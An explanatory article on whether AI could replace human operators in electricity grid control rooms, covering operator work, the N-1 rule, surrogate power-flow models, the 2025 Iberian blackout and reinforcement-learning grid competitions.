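# Can AI replace human operators in power-system control rooms?

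## What control-room operators do and what is already automatic

An electricity grid is the network of lines, transformers and switches that carries power from generators to customers. The transmission grid carries it over long distances at high voltage, and distribution grids take it from there to towns, factories and houses. Grid companies run these networks from control rooms, where operators (called dispatchers in some countries) monitor the grid and order or carry out the actions that keep it within safe limits. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now analyse the same data as operators and propose or carry out some of the same actions. How far they could replace operators depends on what operators do and on how much of the grid already runs automatically, as a good deal of it has for decades.

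### Frequency, voltage and line limits

Grids store very little energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability rules for the continent. Its reference text *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) treats an interconnected grid as a single large machine in which all the generators turn in step. Their shared speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency rises when power plants feed in more than customers use and falls when they feed in less.

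Voltage is more local and depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment and does no useful work. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes how a long line feeds reactive power into the grid when lightly loaded, which raises the voltage, and absorbs it when heavily loaded, which lowers the voltage. High voltage can ruin a transformer's insulation and low voltage can start a voltage collapse, so operators correct them by switching in reactors, which absorb reactive power, or capacitors, which supply it, or by changing a generator's voltage setting.

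Lines and transformers also have heat limits. An overloaded line gets hot and sags towards the trees below. The North American blackout of August 2003 began when three lines sagged into trees. Relays disconnect equipment loaded too far above its rating. The power then shifts to other lines, which can overload and disconnect in turn.

North America divides grid operation among several kinds of organisation. Anderson and colleagues count 180 companies that run transmission grids and 18 reliability coordinators, each of which oversees a region and can give binding orders to the grid companies in it. Balancing authorities match generation to demand, which the transmission companies do themselves in Germany.

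Operators in distribution control rooms see much less of their networks. In July 2020, the Power Engineering Society of the German engineering association VDE (VDE ETG) reported in *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung* that German operators ran the 110-kilovolt grid by remote control. On local medium-voltage networks, they mostly told staff on site what to switch, then entered the new switch positions in their own system. Hardly any control rooms ran the low-voltage networks. Solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps are now pushing these grids towards their limits, and VDE (2023) concluded that only active, automated operation could cope.

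### A shift at the desk

A shift starts with a handover, usually by checklist. The operator then monitors the grid through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects measurements and sends remote commands to equipment. Even a small or mid-sized transmission control room receives thousands of measurements every few seconds, and some are missing or wrong. For example, if meters report 123 MW flowing into a substation and 80 and 40 MW flowing out, at least one of them is off. The energy management system, the control-room software that builds on SCADA, therefore starts by estimating the most likely condition of the whole grid. This step, called state estimation, finds the voltages that best fit all the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters.

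The software then tests contingencies, which are possible losses of a line, generator or other element. It removes each element from its model in turn and recalculates the resulting flows and voltages. A single run for the western part of North America can cover more than 9,000 contingencies. NERC's rules require this assessment every 30 minutes, but Anderson and colleagues found that most companies run it every five, which leaves them time to repair the model if a calculation fails. If the software can't find a solution for a contingency, the operator usually phones an engineer to find out whether the model contains an error or the grid really would collapse.

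When the program finds a problem, experienced operators recognise a pattern from earlier events and think of one remedy, rather than comparing every option, according to Anderson and colleagues. They imagine its effect, check it with a simulation if there is time, and consider another remedy only if the first falls short. They start with remedies that cost nothing, such as switching capacitors or reactors, or a topology action, which means opening or closing switches so that power takes different paths. Redispatch, which means changing the output of power plants to relieve an overloaded part of the grid, costs money and comes later. The last resort is load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest. The operator also has to check that a remedy for one contingency does not make another worse, and may need the reliability coordinator's consent.

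To do all this, operators need some knowledge of what the program leaves out. Its usual calculation compares the steady state before a loss with the steady state after it, on the assumption that the grid moves from one to the other without violent swings. It also does not follow a cascade of outages to its end.

Much of the rest is planned work. Crews normally cannot repair a live line, so someone has to decide when the grid can do without it, write the switching sequence and return the line to service afterwards. At SDG&E, a grid company in California, outage coordinators do this job, processing requests with engineers, field staff and the system operator that runs most of the state's grid (SDG&E, 2026). A reliability coordinator can refuse or postpone an outage if studies for the next day show problems.

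Most control actions still go through people who talk to each other, often by telephone, and the receiver repeats each order back. In an example from the trade magazine T&D World, a caller reports a transformer on fire, and the operator must immediately cut off that circuit while keeping the city supplied through the other. Operators faced a harder case when a storm hit Ohio in June 2022. During a heat wave before the storm, the reliability coordinator had cancelled 22 planned outages. After the first lines fell, the coordinator and the grid company studied what would happen if five elements were lost together. Based on that study, they called for 500 MW of load shedding, which cut off customers who still had power, although those failures had not yet happened. They stayed on the phone throughout, comparing line ratings and working out at which substations a cut would help most.

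In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki, who directs power-systems research at a US national laboratory, argues that operators most need help during abnormal hours like these. The paper gives a figure of 1,000 alarms an hour for an alarm flood. European law also defines an "alert state" short of emergency. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a grid whose flows and voltages are still within limits is in this state if, for example, its reserves have been more than 20% short for over half an hour and there is no way to make up the shortfall.

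After a blackout, operators restore the grid piece by piece. Unloaded lines raise the voltage, so operators tend to start along lower-voltage routes and connect reactors before they energise the higher-voltage lines. Restoration after the blackout of 28 April 2025 took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

In an interview and questionnaire study at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Svensson found that control-room operators' work had shifted from monitoring towards taking action because the power system had become more volatile.

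### The N-1 rule in an example

Operators use much of their judgement to meet the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element.

For example, two parallel lines might supply a city, each able to carry 100 MW. One carries 80 MW and the other 40 MW, because power divides between parallel paths according to their impedance, and the second line has twice as much. Neither is overloaded, but if the first line trips, all 120 MW moves to the second, which is then 20 MW over its limit. The same happens to the first line if the second trips. The operator therefore has to cut the transfer to 100 MW before either line fails. One way is redispatch, in which a plant at the far end lowers its output by 20 MW and a plant near the city raises its output by the same amount. The lines then carry about 67 and 33 MW. Customers notice nothing, but someone has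 to pay for the more expensive plant near the city to guard against a line trip that will probably not happen that day.

In a real grid, this arithmetic is only approximate. Anderson and colleagues show a simulated case in which two lines each run at 70% of their limit. An operator would estimate that losing one line puts the other at 140%. The simulation gives 134.8%, presumably because some of the power flows along another path. The operator's estimate is accurate enough to warn of an overload, but not to set a power plant's output.

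If a line trips, EU rules require the grid company to get back within the N-1 rule as soon as it reasonably can, according to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*. The city in the example now depends on one line, so the operator starts looking for local generation or another route.

Instead of paying to adjust flows before a failure, grid companies could correct them immediately afterwards, which would let existing lines carry more power. VDE ETG's 2020 paper calls this curative operation. The corrections would have to be so fast that grid companies would need to automate more of them. This is one of the stronger practical reasons to take the operator out of the loop for this task.

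### From milliseconds to hours

Grid control runs on several clocks at once, and people appear only on the slow ones.

| Function | Typical time | What or who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Tens of milliseconds | Devices in the substation |
| Frequency response | Seconds | Governors on generators; motors |
| Automatic generation control | New data at least every six seconds; effect within minutes | Control-centre computer |
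| Market dispatch | About five minutes in US markets | Optimisation software, under an operator's eye |
| Remedies for limit violations | Often 15 to 30 minutes | Operator |
| Outage planning, restoration | Hours to days | Operators and planners |

Relays detect a short circuit and trip the breakers around it, normally in less than a tenth of a second. They mostly use local measurements and do not depend on the control room. Frequency response is also mostly local. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) attributes it mainly to generator governors, which raise a plant's output when the frequency drops, and to motors, which then draw less power.

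Automatic generation control corrects the error that these leave. The computer adds two errors: how far the area's exchange with its neighbours is from schedule, and how far the frequency is from its target, converted into megawatts. Suppose an area exports 50 MW too little while the frequency is 0.02 hertz low, and its agreed contribution is 1,000 MW per hertz. The total error is 50 + 20 = 70 MW, so the computer signals the plants to produce 70 MW more. NERC's *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1* limits the age of the data to six seconds. According to *Secondary Control* (2025), in the online reference work PS-Wiki, the correction takes minutes and dispatchers add manual adjustments.

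Even load shedding can be automatic when there is no time for a person to decide. If the frequency falls far enough, relays in Germany can disconnect up to half of all load in steps without anyone's permission. When there is a quarter of an hour to act, as there was in Ohio, operators decide whether to shed load. So the seriousness of an action has never determined who performs it. Engineers automated the cases where a person would be too slow and where they could write down the right response in advance. They left operators the cases where the right response depends on the weather, a half-finished repair, a doubtful reading or a neighbour's plans.

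The Iberian blackout of 2025 shows how actions on these different timescales can work against each other. In the half hour before it, power and voltage in the Spanish grid were oscillating, and operators responded with measures that included reducing exports to France, as Power Peak Digest reports. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, concludes that the agreed measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. At 12:32:57 the first of three large groups of generators tripped, and within 24 seconds, by 12:33:21, all alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic load shedding operated, but it is designed to correct a shortage of generation, and the problem was excess voltage. Reactors could have absorbed some of the excess, but about 42% of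 Spain's reactor capacity was unconnected, and operators did not have enough time to switch it in by hand.

The evidence makes only a narrow case for AI, because part of the problem could have been handled without it. Many renewable plants in Spain had controls that did not respond to voltage at all, and ENTSO-E considers the solutions already technically feasible. An ordinary automatic controller could have switched a reactor. But half an hour earlier, no relay would have weighed damping the oscillations against the rise in voltage, which is the kind of decision an AI would have to make if it took over the operator's work.

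### Four modes and six stages

An AI can take part in such a decision in four ways, and the two-line example serves for all of them.

In **advice**, the AI supplies information or options, and the operator decides and acts. For example, the AI might report that the loss of either line would overload the other by 20 MW and list the plants that could help. In **approval**, the AI prepares a specific action, such as lowering output by 20 MW at one plant and raising it by 20 MW at another, and the action happens only if the operator approves it. In **supervised automatic operation**, the AI sends those instructions by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, provided the operator is still paying attention. In **unsupervised automatic operation**, the AI acts with no operator watching.

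VDE ETG's 2020 paper has a different scale, which borrows from the levels of automation for cars:

- Stage 0: operators decide from measurements and carry out their decisions by remote control.
- Stage 1: a background function supplies information (1a) or proposes actions on which the operator decides (1b).
- Stage 2: the operator starts a function, which then runs without further release.
- Stage 3: a condition that the operator defined earlier starts the function.
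- Stage 4: normal operation and common faults run automatically, and operators step in for rare disturbances.
- Stage 5: the grid needs no operator, apart from someone to set its goals and rules and start the system.

The scale is still in use. A team was revising it in 2024, according to *Aktuelle Ergebnisse zur Aktualisierung der Roadmap Netzautomatisierung* (2024), and the German publisher Haufe applied the original version to AI agents in September 2026. But its stages do not correspond one-to-one with the four modes. Stage 1 includes both advice and approval, though working out a redispatch from a list of plants is a different job from releasing a finished order. Stages 2 and 3 differ in what starts the function, and neither specifies whether anyone watches it afterwards. At stage 3, for example, a relay runs unsupervised, while an operator may follow every step a voltage controller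 takes. Stages 4 and 5 describe an entire grid, whereas a grid company can choose a mode separately for each function.

Another gap, which matters for AI, is that Stage 3 covers any function that starts on a set condition, whether it follows a fixed rule that an engineer can read or a trained model whose response to a new situation nobody has written down. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten* proposes a more practical test, based on whether the system can only read data or can also change something. Advice needs only read access. In the other modes, the AI's output must have a path to the equipment, though in approval mode an operator has to click first.

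The 2020 paper placed every existing control-room function somewhere in stages 0 to 3. Redispatch was at stage 1b, and the operator typically gave the final release. The paper called for redispatch to reach stage 3 within ten years. It described stages 4 and 5 as unlikely for whole grids in that time, but said parts of the local distribution grid might reach stage 4 in normal operation.

### What "replacement" can mean

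People who argue about replacing operators often mean different things. An AI can take over a **task**, as computers did with the second-by-second adjustment of power plants, while the control rooms kept their staff. It can make a **post** unnecessary, so that a shift needs one desk fewer or an outage coordinator's job disappears. Grid companies have an interest in this, and VDE ETG lists limiting the need for personnel among the aims of automation, although in the context of a growing workload. Or an AI can take the **final authority**, the power to decide what happens when the software and the person disagree. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik* (Stiasny, Mirz and colleagues, 2025) says that qualified staff should keep the final decision even as the use of AI grows, and should be trained to judge its recommendations.

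Any of these changes can happen without the others. A grid company might automate nearly every routine task and still keep all its posts, because it needs enough people for the worst night of the year. It might also cut the shift to one person and leave that person with full authority. Stage 4 of the German scale comes close to this. Automation runs the grid on ordinary days, and the operator takes over in a rare disturbance, when alarms are already coming in.

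## What faster computation changes in grid operation

Control-room computers already test thousands of contingencies every few minutes. The most common argument for giving AI a larger part in grid operation is that it could test far more of them, far sooner. In its strongest form, the argument is that operators have time to study only a few of the situations that could arise, so they can miss a dangerous combination, and that they keep line capacity free for failures they could not correct fast enough. An AI that had worked through millions of cases in advance and prepared a remedy for each would find the dangerous combinations and free some of that capacity. It could also act during a cascade that is over too quickly for operators to respond.

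ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning would help its operators decide faster at critical moments. Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, made a bolder argument at a government summit in July 2026. According to Power Magazine, he said there can be billions of plausible scenarios for the grid, and called it "crazy" that operators analyse only a few.

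The effect of faster computation on grid operation depends on how accurate the faster calculations are and how much of their time operators currently spend on calculation.

### How a power-flow calculation works

Most of these scenarios depend on one calculation, the power flow, which finds the voltage at every node of the grid and the flow on every line for a given pattern of generation and consumption. Four quantities describe a node: the size of its voltage, the angle of its voltage (how far its wave runs ahead of or behind the wave at a reference node), its active power and its reactive power. The input data supply two of these, and the program calculates the other two. For a town, the inputs are the active and reactive power it draws. For a power plant, they are usually its active power and the voltage it maintains.

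Physics links the four. Take a line with reactance X and negligible losses, with voltage V₁ at the near end, V₂ at the far end and an angle θ between them. The active power P and reactive power Q that arrive at the far end are:

P = V₁V₂ sin θ / X

Q = V₂(V₁ cos θ − V₂) / X

At every node, the flows on all its lines have to add up to what the node produces or consumes. Because the unknowns multiply each other and sit inside sines and cosines, no formula gives the answer for a whole grid. The usual program therefore starts with a guess and improves it:

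1. It sets every unknown voltage to its nominal value and every angle to zero, or starts from the last solution.
2. It calculates the power that each node would have at those voltages and compares it with the input data.
3. It works out how each mismatch would respond to a small change in each voltage and angle, and solves the resulting linear equations for a set of corrections.
4. It applies the corrections and goes back to step 2, until the mismatches are negligible.

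For example, a plant might hold one end of a line at nominal voltage while a town at the other end draws 60% of the maximum active power the line can deliver, and no reactive power. The first correction changes only the angle, to about 17 degrees. The second lowers the town's voltage to 95.2% of nominal, and the third to 94.9%, which is correct to the last digit. A grid of 10,000 nodes has nearly 20,000 unknowns but needs the same steps, and the program repeats them for every contingency.

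### Surrogate models and their errors

A surrogate model is a trained model that approximates a slower physical calculation. To build one for the power flow, developers solve many thousands of cases with the usual iterative method, then train a neural network to predict the voltages and flows directly from the inputs. The network replaces the repeated guesses and corrections with a fixed series of multiplications, and a graphics processor can run thousands of cases in parallel.

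A grid foundation model applies the same idea to a wider range of conditions, so that one model can serve several tasks. Hamann's teams trained theirs on voltages, power and frequency. Hamann reported speedups of up to a thousandfold for studies of whether the grid can connect a new data centre. These studies now take months or years, and Hamann said the model could run them in minutes. They are part of planning, and operators do not wait for them during a shift. A thousandfold speedup would cut a month of pure computing to about 43 minutes, but it would not shorten the wait for data or for a decision. Power Magazine's account gives no error figures.

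The neural network in *CANOS* (2024), by Piloto and colleagues at Google DeepMind, solves a related and harder problem, the optimal power flow, which also chooses the cheapest output for every power plant. It came within 1% of the true lowest cost, took as little as 33 to 65 milliseconds, and worked on test grids of up to 10,000 nodes. But a schedule that close to the lowest cost can still overload a line.

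The line to the town shows why the errors matter most near the grid's limits. If p is the town's load as a share of the maximum, the exact voltage is the square root of (1 + √(1 − p²))/2. A quadratic curve through the exact results at loads of 0, 30 and 60% can serve as a very crude surrogate.

| Load, as a share of the maximum | Exact voltage | Voltage from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
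| 80% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| 90% | 84.7% | 88.1% |
| 100% | 70.7% | 85.2% |
| 105% | No solution | 83.6% |

The curve is accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point within the range of its data. Beyond that range it overestimates the voltage, and at 105% it gives a plausible voltage for a state that cannot exist. The usual program would fail to find a solution at 105%, and that failure would serve as a warning.

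A real neural network is far more accurate than this curve, and developers can add stressed cases to its training data. But the grid's response is still most nonlinear near the limit, and a well-run grid seldom operates there, so past operation supplies few examples. A contingency can move the grid close to the limit in one step. One safeguard is to put the surrogate's voltages into step 2 of the usual program, which shows how badly they violate the physics and takes much less computation than a full solution.

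Even a small, steady error can matter near a limit. If a surrogate model's line flows are typically wrong by 2 MW, the error is harmless when a line with a 100 MW limit carries 60 MW. At 99 MW, the same error determines whether the operator gets a warning. It therefore makes sense to use the surrogate to clear the easy cases and pass the close ones to the exact calculation.

### From calculation to decision

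A hypothetical grid of 10,000 elements has about 50 million possible pairs of failures (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). Checking them all at 10 milliseconds each would take about 139 hours on one processor. A thousandfold speedup would cut that to about 8 minutes. It would also cut the time to check the 10,000 single failures that the N-1 rule covers from 100 seconds to a tenth of a second.

Operators could then see the risk from double failures within the hour in which it arises. But a thousand ordinary processors would also finish the pairs in 8 minutes, without approximation, so part of the surrogate's benefit is that it needs less hardware. If 1% of the pairs are close enough to a limit to need the exact calculation after filtering, those 500,000 cases take another 83 minutes on one processor.

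Faster computation does not remove the need to choose which cases to study either. In the Ohio storm of 2022, the reliability coordinator and the grid company knew where lines had already fallen, so they studied the loss of one particular set of five elements together. The same 10,000 elements contain about 8 × 10¹⁷ sets of five, and studying them all would take some 260,000 years even at the thousandfold speed.

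The whole decision speeds up much less than the calculation. Suppose an operator's response to a problem takes the following times, which are again illustrative.

| Step | Now | With faster analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Analysis | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Choice | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Coordination | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Switching | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
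| Total | 44 minutes | 15 minutes |

Making the analysis 30 times as fast makes the whole decision only about three times as fast, because the other steps still take 14 minutes. Checking a machine's proposal may also take an operator longer than the three minutes allowed here for the choice. The gain is still worth having, because operators often have 15 to 30 minutes to relieve an overload, and cutting the decision from 44 minutes to 15 may make it just fast enough. Some control rooms in China already report time saved in daily work.

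To get well below 14 minutes, the grid company has to shorten the steps in which people choose, telephone and switch. Better computation cannot shorten those steps while the AI only advises. The company would have to let the AI act automatically instead of advising or waiting for approval, and that change needs its own justification.

Faster computation also doesn't correct errors in its inputs. Measurements may be missing or wrong, and the grid model may misrepresent the equipment. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes how models used in Brazil in 2023 did not capture the behaviour of plants that connect through inverters, the electronics that link solar panels and most wind turbines to the grid. The grid company did not know how much risk it was running. When one 500-kilovolt line tripped, the resulting cascade cut power to about 30 million people.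 A surrogate trained on those models would have reproduced their errors.

The calculation also needs an objective, such as minimizing cost within a set of limits. If those limits are wrong, the answer can be unsafe, however fast the program runs.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain's blackout is a good test of the argument because the problem developed slowly but the final collapse took seconds. pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) dates the first alarm to 31 January, when abnormal voltage pushed a Spanish nuclear plant to the limit of the reactive power it could absorb. EPRI reports that on 22 April the voltage in the southwest rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes, passing 435 kilovolts, the upper limit for Spain's 400-kilovolt grid. Two days later it fell just as fast.

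Red Eléctrica, Spain's transmission grid company, had scheduled ten large plants to regulate voltage on 28 April, two of them in the southwest. One of those two broke down the evening before. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records that another unit replaced it overnight and that Red Eléctrica, after security assessments in the morning, decided not to replace it for the rest of the day. By EPRI's count, fewer large plants regulated voltage that day than on any other day that year.

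The voltage began to swing noticeably at about 10:30, and two oscillations followed. The first began at 12:03, repeated about every 1.6 seconds, and swung the voltage at one substation by more than 30 kilovolts from peak to trough. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that ENTSO-E's panel traced it to power electronics in southern Spain. The second began at 12:19 and was a slower, familiar kind, in which generators in Spain and Portugal swing against those in eastern Europe.

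The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) gives a minute-by-minute account of how operators responded to the oscillations. They followed a protocol that Spain and France had agreed for such cases. They cut scheduled exports to France by 800 MW and later lowered them further, to 1,000 MW. Between late morning and 12:25, they reconnected ten 400-kilovolt lines. They switched shunt reactors off while the oscillations pulled the voltage down, then switched five on between 12:26 and 12:28 as it rose. They also looked for another plant in the south to regulate voltage, but the quickest needed an hour and a half to start.

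These measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains why. A line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of its current. If operators connect a second, identical line beside a loaded one, each carries half the original current and absorbs a quarter as much reactive power. Together they absorb half of what the first line did alone but produce twice as much, and the surplus raises the voltage. Reducing exports has a similar effect because it lowers the current.

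Digital Substation notes that the system had met the N-1 rule all morning, according to the grid companies' own calculations. At 12:30 the voltage was between 410 and 420 kilovolts and falling, and the events that followed took 90 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb across Spain, at one substation from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and 355 MW of generation goes with it |
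| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation near Badajoz trips |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |
| 12:33:30 | The peninsula has no voltage |

In the first minute, large renewable plants lowered their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their active power output. A plant that absorbs 10 units at full output absorbs only 5 at half output, even if the voltage is already too high. So the drop in output raised the voltage, and this tripped other plants, which then absorbed no reactive power. Rooftop solar systems were also switching off, but the grid companies couldn't see this. Automatic load shedding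 then disconnected customers whose equipment had also been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further.

ENTSO-E's panel found several causes. Besides the fixed ratio and the hand-operated reactors, several conventional plants had not absorbed as much reactive power as they should have. Spain let its grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, but some plants only had to stay connected up to that voltage. Others disconnected even earlier because their protection settings were wrong, and the panel found that at least ten disconnections broke the rules. In the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

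### Where speed could have helped in Spain

The panel investigated the causes of the blackout but did not test whether AI would have prevented it, so any answer is inference. The answer also differs from one stage of the day to the next.

Engineers had hours to run calculations the evening before and that morning. Red Eléctrica (2025) has explained that its calculations always assumed that every plant met its voltage duties. A program a thousand times faster would have produced the same reassuring result if it made the same assumption. To expose the problem, someone had to compare the reactive power each plant was absorbing with the amount it was required to absorb, which is a simple subtraction. Faster computation could still have helped indirectly. When a study takes almost no time, engineers can add cases in which two or three plants fall short of their duties, and such a case might have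 shown how thin the margin was.

Faster analysis could have helped most between 12:03 and 12:30. Contingency programs run only every few minutes, and EPRI points out that rapid switching can outpace them. In one ten-minute stretch, operators switched out 17 reactors, connected 5 lines and changed 2 voltage settings on direct-current links, an average of one action every 25 seconds. A program that runs every five minutes would have run only once for every dozen actions. A surrogate that tests all single failures in a tenth of a second could have run after each action, and might have shown that the measures used to damp the oscillations were using up the voltage margin.

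This case is weaker because nobody has published which programs Red Eléctrica's control room had or what they showed. EPRI's review, which raises the question, also received funding from Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with plants in Spain and an interest in the answer.

The voltage limits would also have misled a faster program. The transformer near Granada tripped because of overvoltage on its lower-voltage side, while the 400-kilovolt side stood at 417.9 kilovolts, well within Spain's limit. The operators' actions would probably have met the requirements of an optimiser set to damp the oscillations and keep voltage below 435 kilovolts. To do better, the optimiser would have needed the true protection settings and data on the behaviour of small solar plants that nobody was measuring. It would also have needed a simulation of fast changes, because a power flow leaves out oscillations.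 That simulation is a separate and heavier calculation, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is among the groups with new US funding to speed up one form of it with AI.

The effect of an action on the grid also takes time to appear. Transformers between the transmission and distribution grids typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before they start to adjust, so operators normally pause between switching actions to see what each has done. A machine that acted every second would often react to a grid that had not yet settled.

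After 12:32:00, analysis could not have helped an operator, because the first large trip came 57 seconds later and detection, choice, coordination and switching alone take 14 minutes in the illustrative example. Automatic voltage control acts fast enough, and the panel recommends it for both reactors and renewable plants. Portugal provides some evidence for it. The country requires its renewable plants to help regulate voltage, and according to Bialek's *Iberian blackout* (2026), it had no voltage problem of its own until the failure in Spain brought down its grid.

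It is less certain that automatic reactors alone would have been enough. The panel's simulations support having a larger reserve of reactive power in general. Red Eléctrica maintains that its reactors worked correctly and that devices which switch in fixed steps cannot replace continuous control by power plants. The company has an interest in blaming the plants, but the physics behind its argument is sound. A controller would also have had to ignore voltage swings that reversed every second or so, or it might have switched reactors in and out with them.

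Voltage control is also old technology. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told reporters that the industry has been able to do it for decades, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*.

Neither faster analysis nor ordinary voltage control would likely have saved the grid from about 12:33:18 onward. The voltage had risen above the level plants were required to withstand, and each new trip raised it further. The relays and load shedding that acted in those seconds were already automatic and fast enough, but they were not designed for a collapse caused by high voltage. The panel wants grid companies to update their defence plans for this kind of event.

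An incident in the Czech Republic that July better supports the argument for faster computation. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), a broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt line. A couple of minutes later, an unexpected drop in generation overloaded other lines. One of them disconnected, and part of the grid split off and collapsed. Power-flow programs calculate overloads well, so a fast one might have found a remedy in time. Operators could hardly have agreed on it and carried it out in a few minutes, so the grid company would have had to approve that kind of remedy in advance and let the software start it.

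## AI trained in simulation to choose grid actions

A fast calculation can show what an action would do to the grid, but it doesn't choose the action. Reinforcement learning is the best-studied way to train an AI to make that choice. The AI tries actions in a simulated grid, receives a reward when they turn out well, and learns to prefer those actions. It needs a simulator because it can't learn by trial and error on a physical grid, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out.

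### Grid operation as a sequence of decisions

Researchers divide time into steps, usually of five minutes. At each step the AI, which they call an agent, receives the state of the grid: the load on every line, the generation and consumption at every node, and the positions of the switches. It picks one of the permitted actions, such as a topology action, a redispatch or doing nothing. The simulator applies the action, moves generation and demand forward by one step, calculates the power flows, and returns the new state and a reward. The rule that turns a state into an action, called the policy, is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability.

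Training looks for the policy π that makes this sum as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, … T

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action the policy chooses in that state, R is the reward for that action in that state, and T is the last step. E is the average over all possible outcomes for weather, demand and equipment failures. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.99, a reward an hour ahead counts for 89% of its value and a reward a day ahead for about 6%.

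Developers use the reward to specify what they want the agent to achieve. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard test tasks developed with several European grid companies, calculates the reward as the sum of three terms. The first gives the agent points for each step the grid survives, the second rewards spare capacity on the lines and turns negative when they overload, and the third subtracts the cost of redispatch and energy losses.

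Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common training method. The agent runs through many simulated weeks, and the program compares the reward that followed each action with the reward it had predicted. Actions that did better than predicted become slightly more likely. PPO limits the size of each change so a few lucky runs cannot distort the policy.

The order of actions matters because the agent cannot switch equipment freely. In the first competition of this kind, the agent could not switch the same equipment again for three steps, and an overloaded line disconnected after two. Switching equipment to relieve one line now could make that equipment unavailable when the agent needs it ten minutes later.

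### Why topology actions are hard to search

Topology actions, the cheaper alternative to redispatch, mainly change connections at a substation's busbars, the metal bars to which lines, generators and customers connect. A substation with two busbars acts as two separate nodes when the switch between them is open. Moving a line from one busbar to the other then changes how power flows well beyond the substation.

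A substation with two busbars and six connections has 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the connections to the bars. Swapping the two bars makes no electrical difference, so only 2⁵ = 32 of these arrangements are distinct. Ten such substations have 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, joint arrangements. If each test took 10 milliseconds, one processor would need more than 350,000 years to test them all, and the result would apply only to the grid conditions at one moment.

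Some arrangements are unusable, for example because they would connect a customer to a busbar with no line, but removing them does little to reduce the number of choices. The formula in *RL2Grid* still gives 55 possible actions out of 64 for a substation with four lines, two generators and one customer.

A program cannot always find a good arrangement of the grid by improving it one switch at a time. In *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026) studied an overloaded European grid on which no single change helped. The simplest remedy they found was to split two substations at once.

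### The competitions

The French grid company RTE started a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, to draw AI researchers to this problem. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) describes the first, which ran for six weeks in 2019 on a test grid of 14 substations and 20 lines. Agents could use only topology actions, and the organisers left out equipment failures. The score rewarded spare capacity, especially on heavily loaded lines. Lowering a line's load from 90% to 80% of its limit earned 0.17 points, while lowering it from 50% to 40% earned 0.09. A cascading failure reduced the score for the whole scenario to zero.

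About 100 people signed up for the competition, and reinforcement learning gave the best results. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the winning team first trained its network to imitate good actions and then improved it by trial and reward. The team also had its agent do nothing until a line's load passed a warning level. All later entries adopted some version of that rule, as Zetto, Schäfer and Huang note in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026).

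The main 2020 competition was much harder. One track used a test grid of 118 substations and the other used part of that grid, with more than 70,000 possible switching actions. Agents could also change the output of power plants. In the "robustness" track, a program called the opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The "adaptability" track changed the share of renewable power between training and test. Each agent had to run the grid for 24 separate weeks. For each week, an agent scored 0 points if it lasted no longer than it would have by doing nothing, 80 if it reached the end, and up to 100 if it also cut operating costs.

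A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both tracks, averaging 59 and 51 points. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* that the team cut the list to 1,000 actions and trained a neural network to choose among them. The team then gained about 10 points by refining the network with an evolutionary method, which varies the network's weights and keeps the versions that do best.

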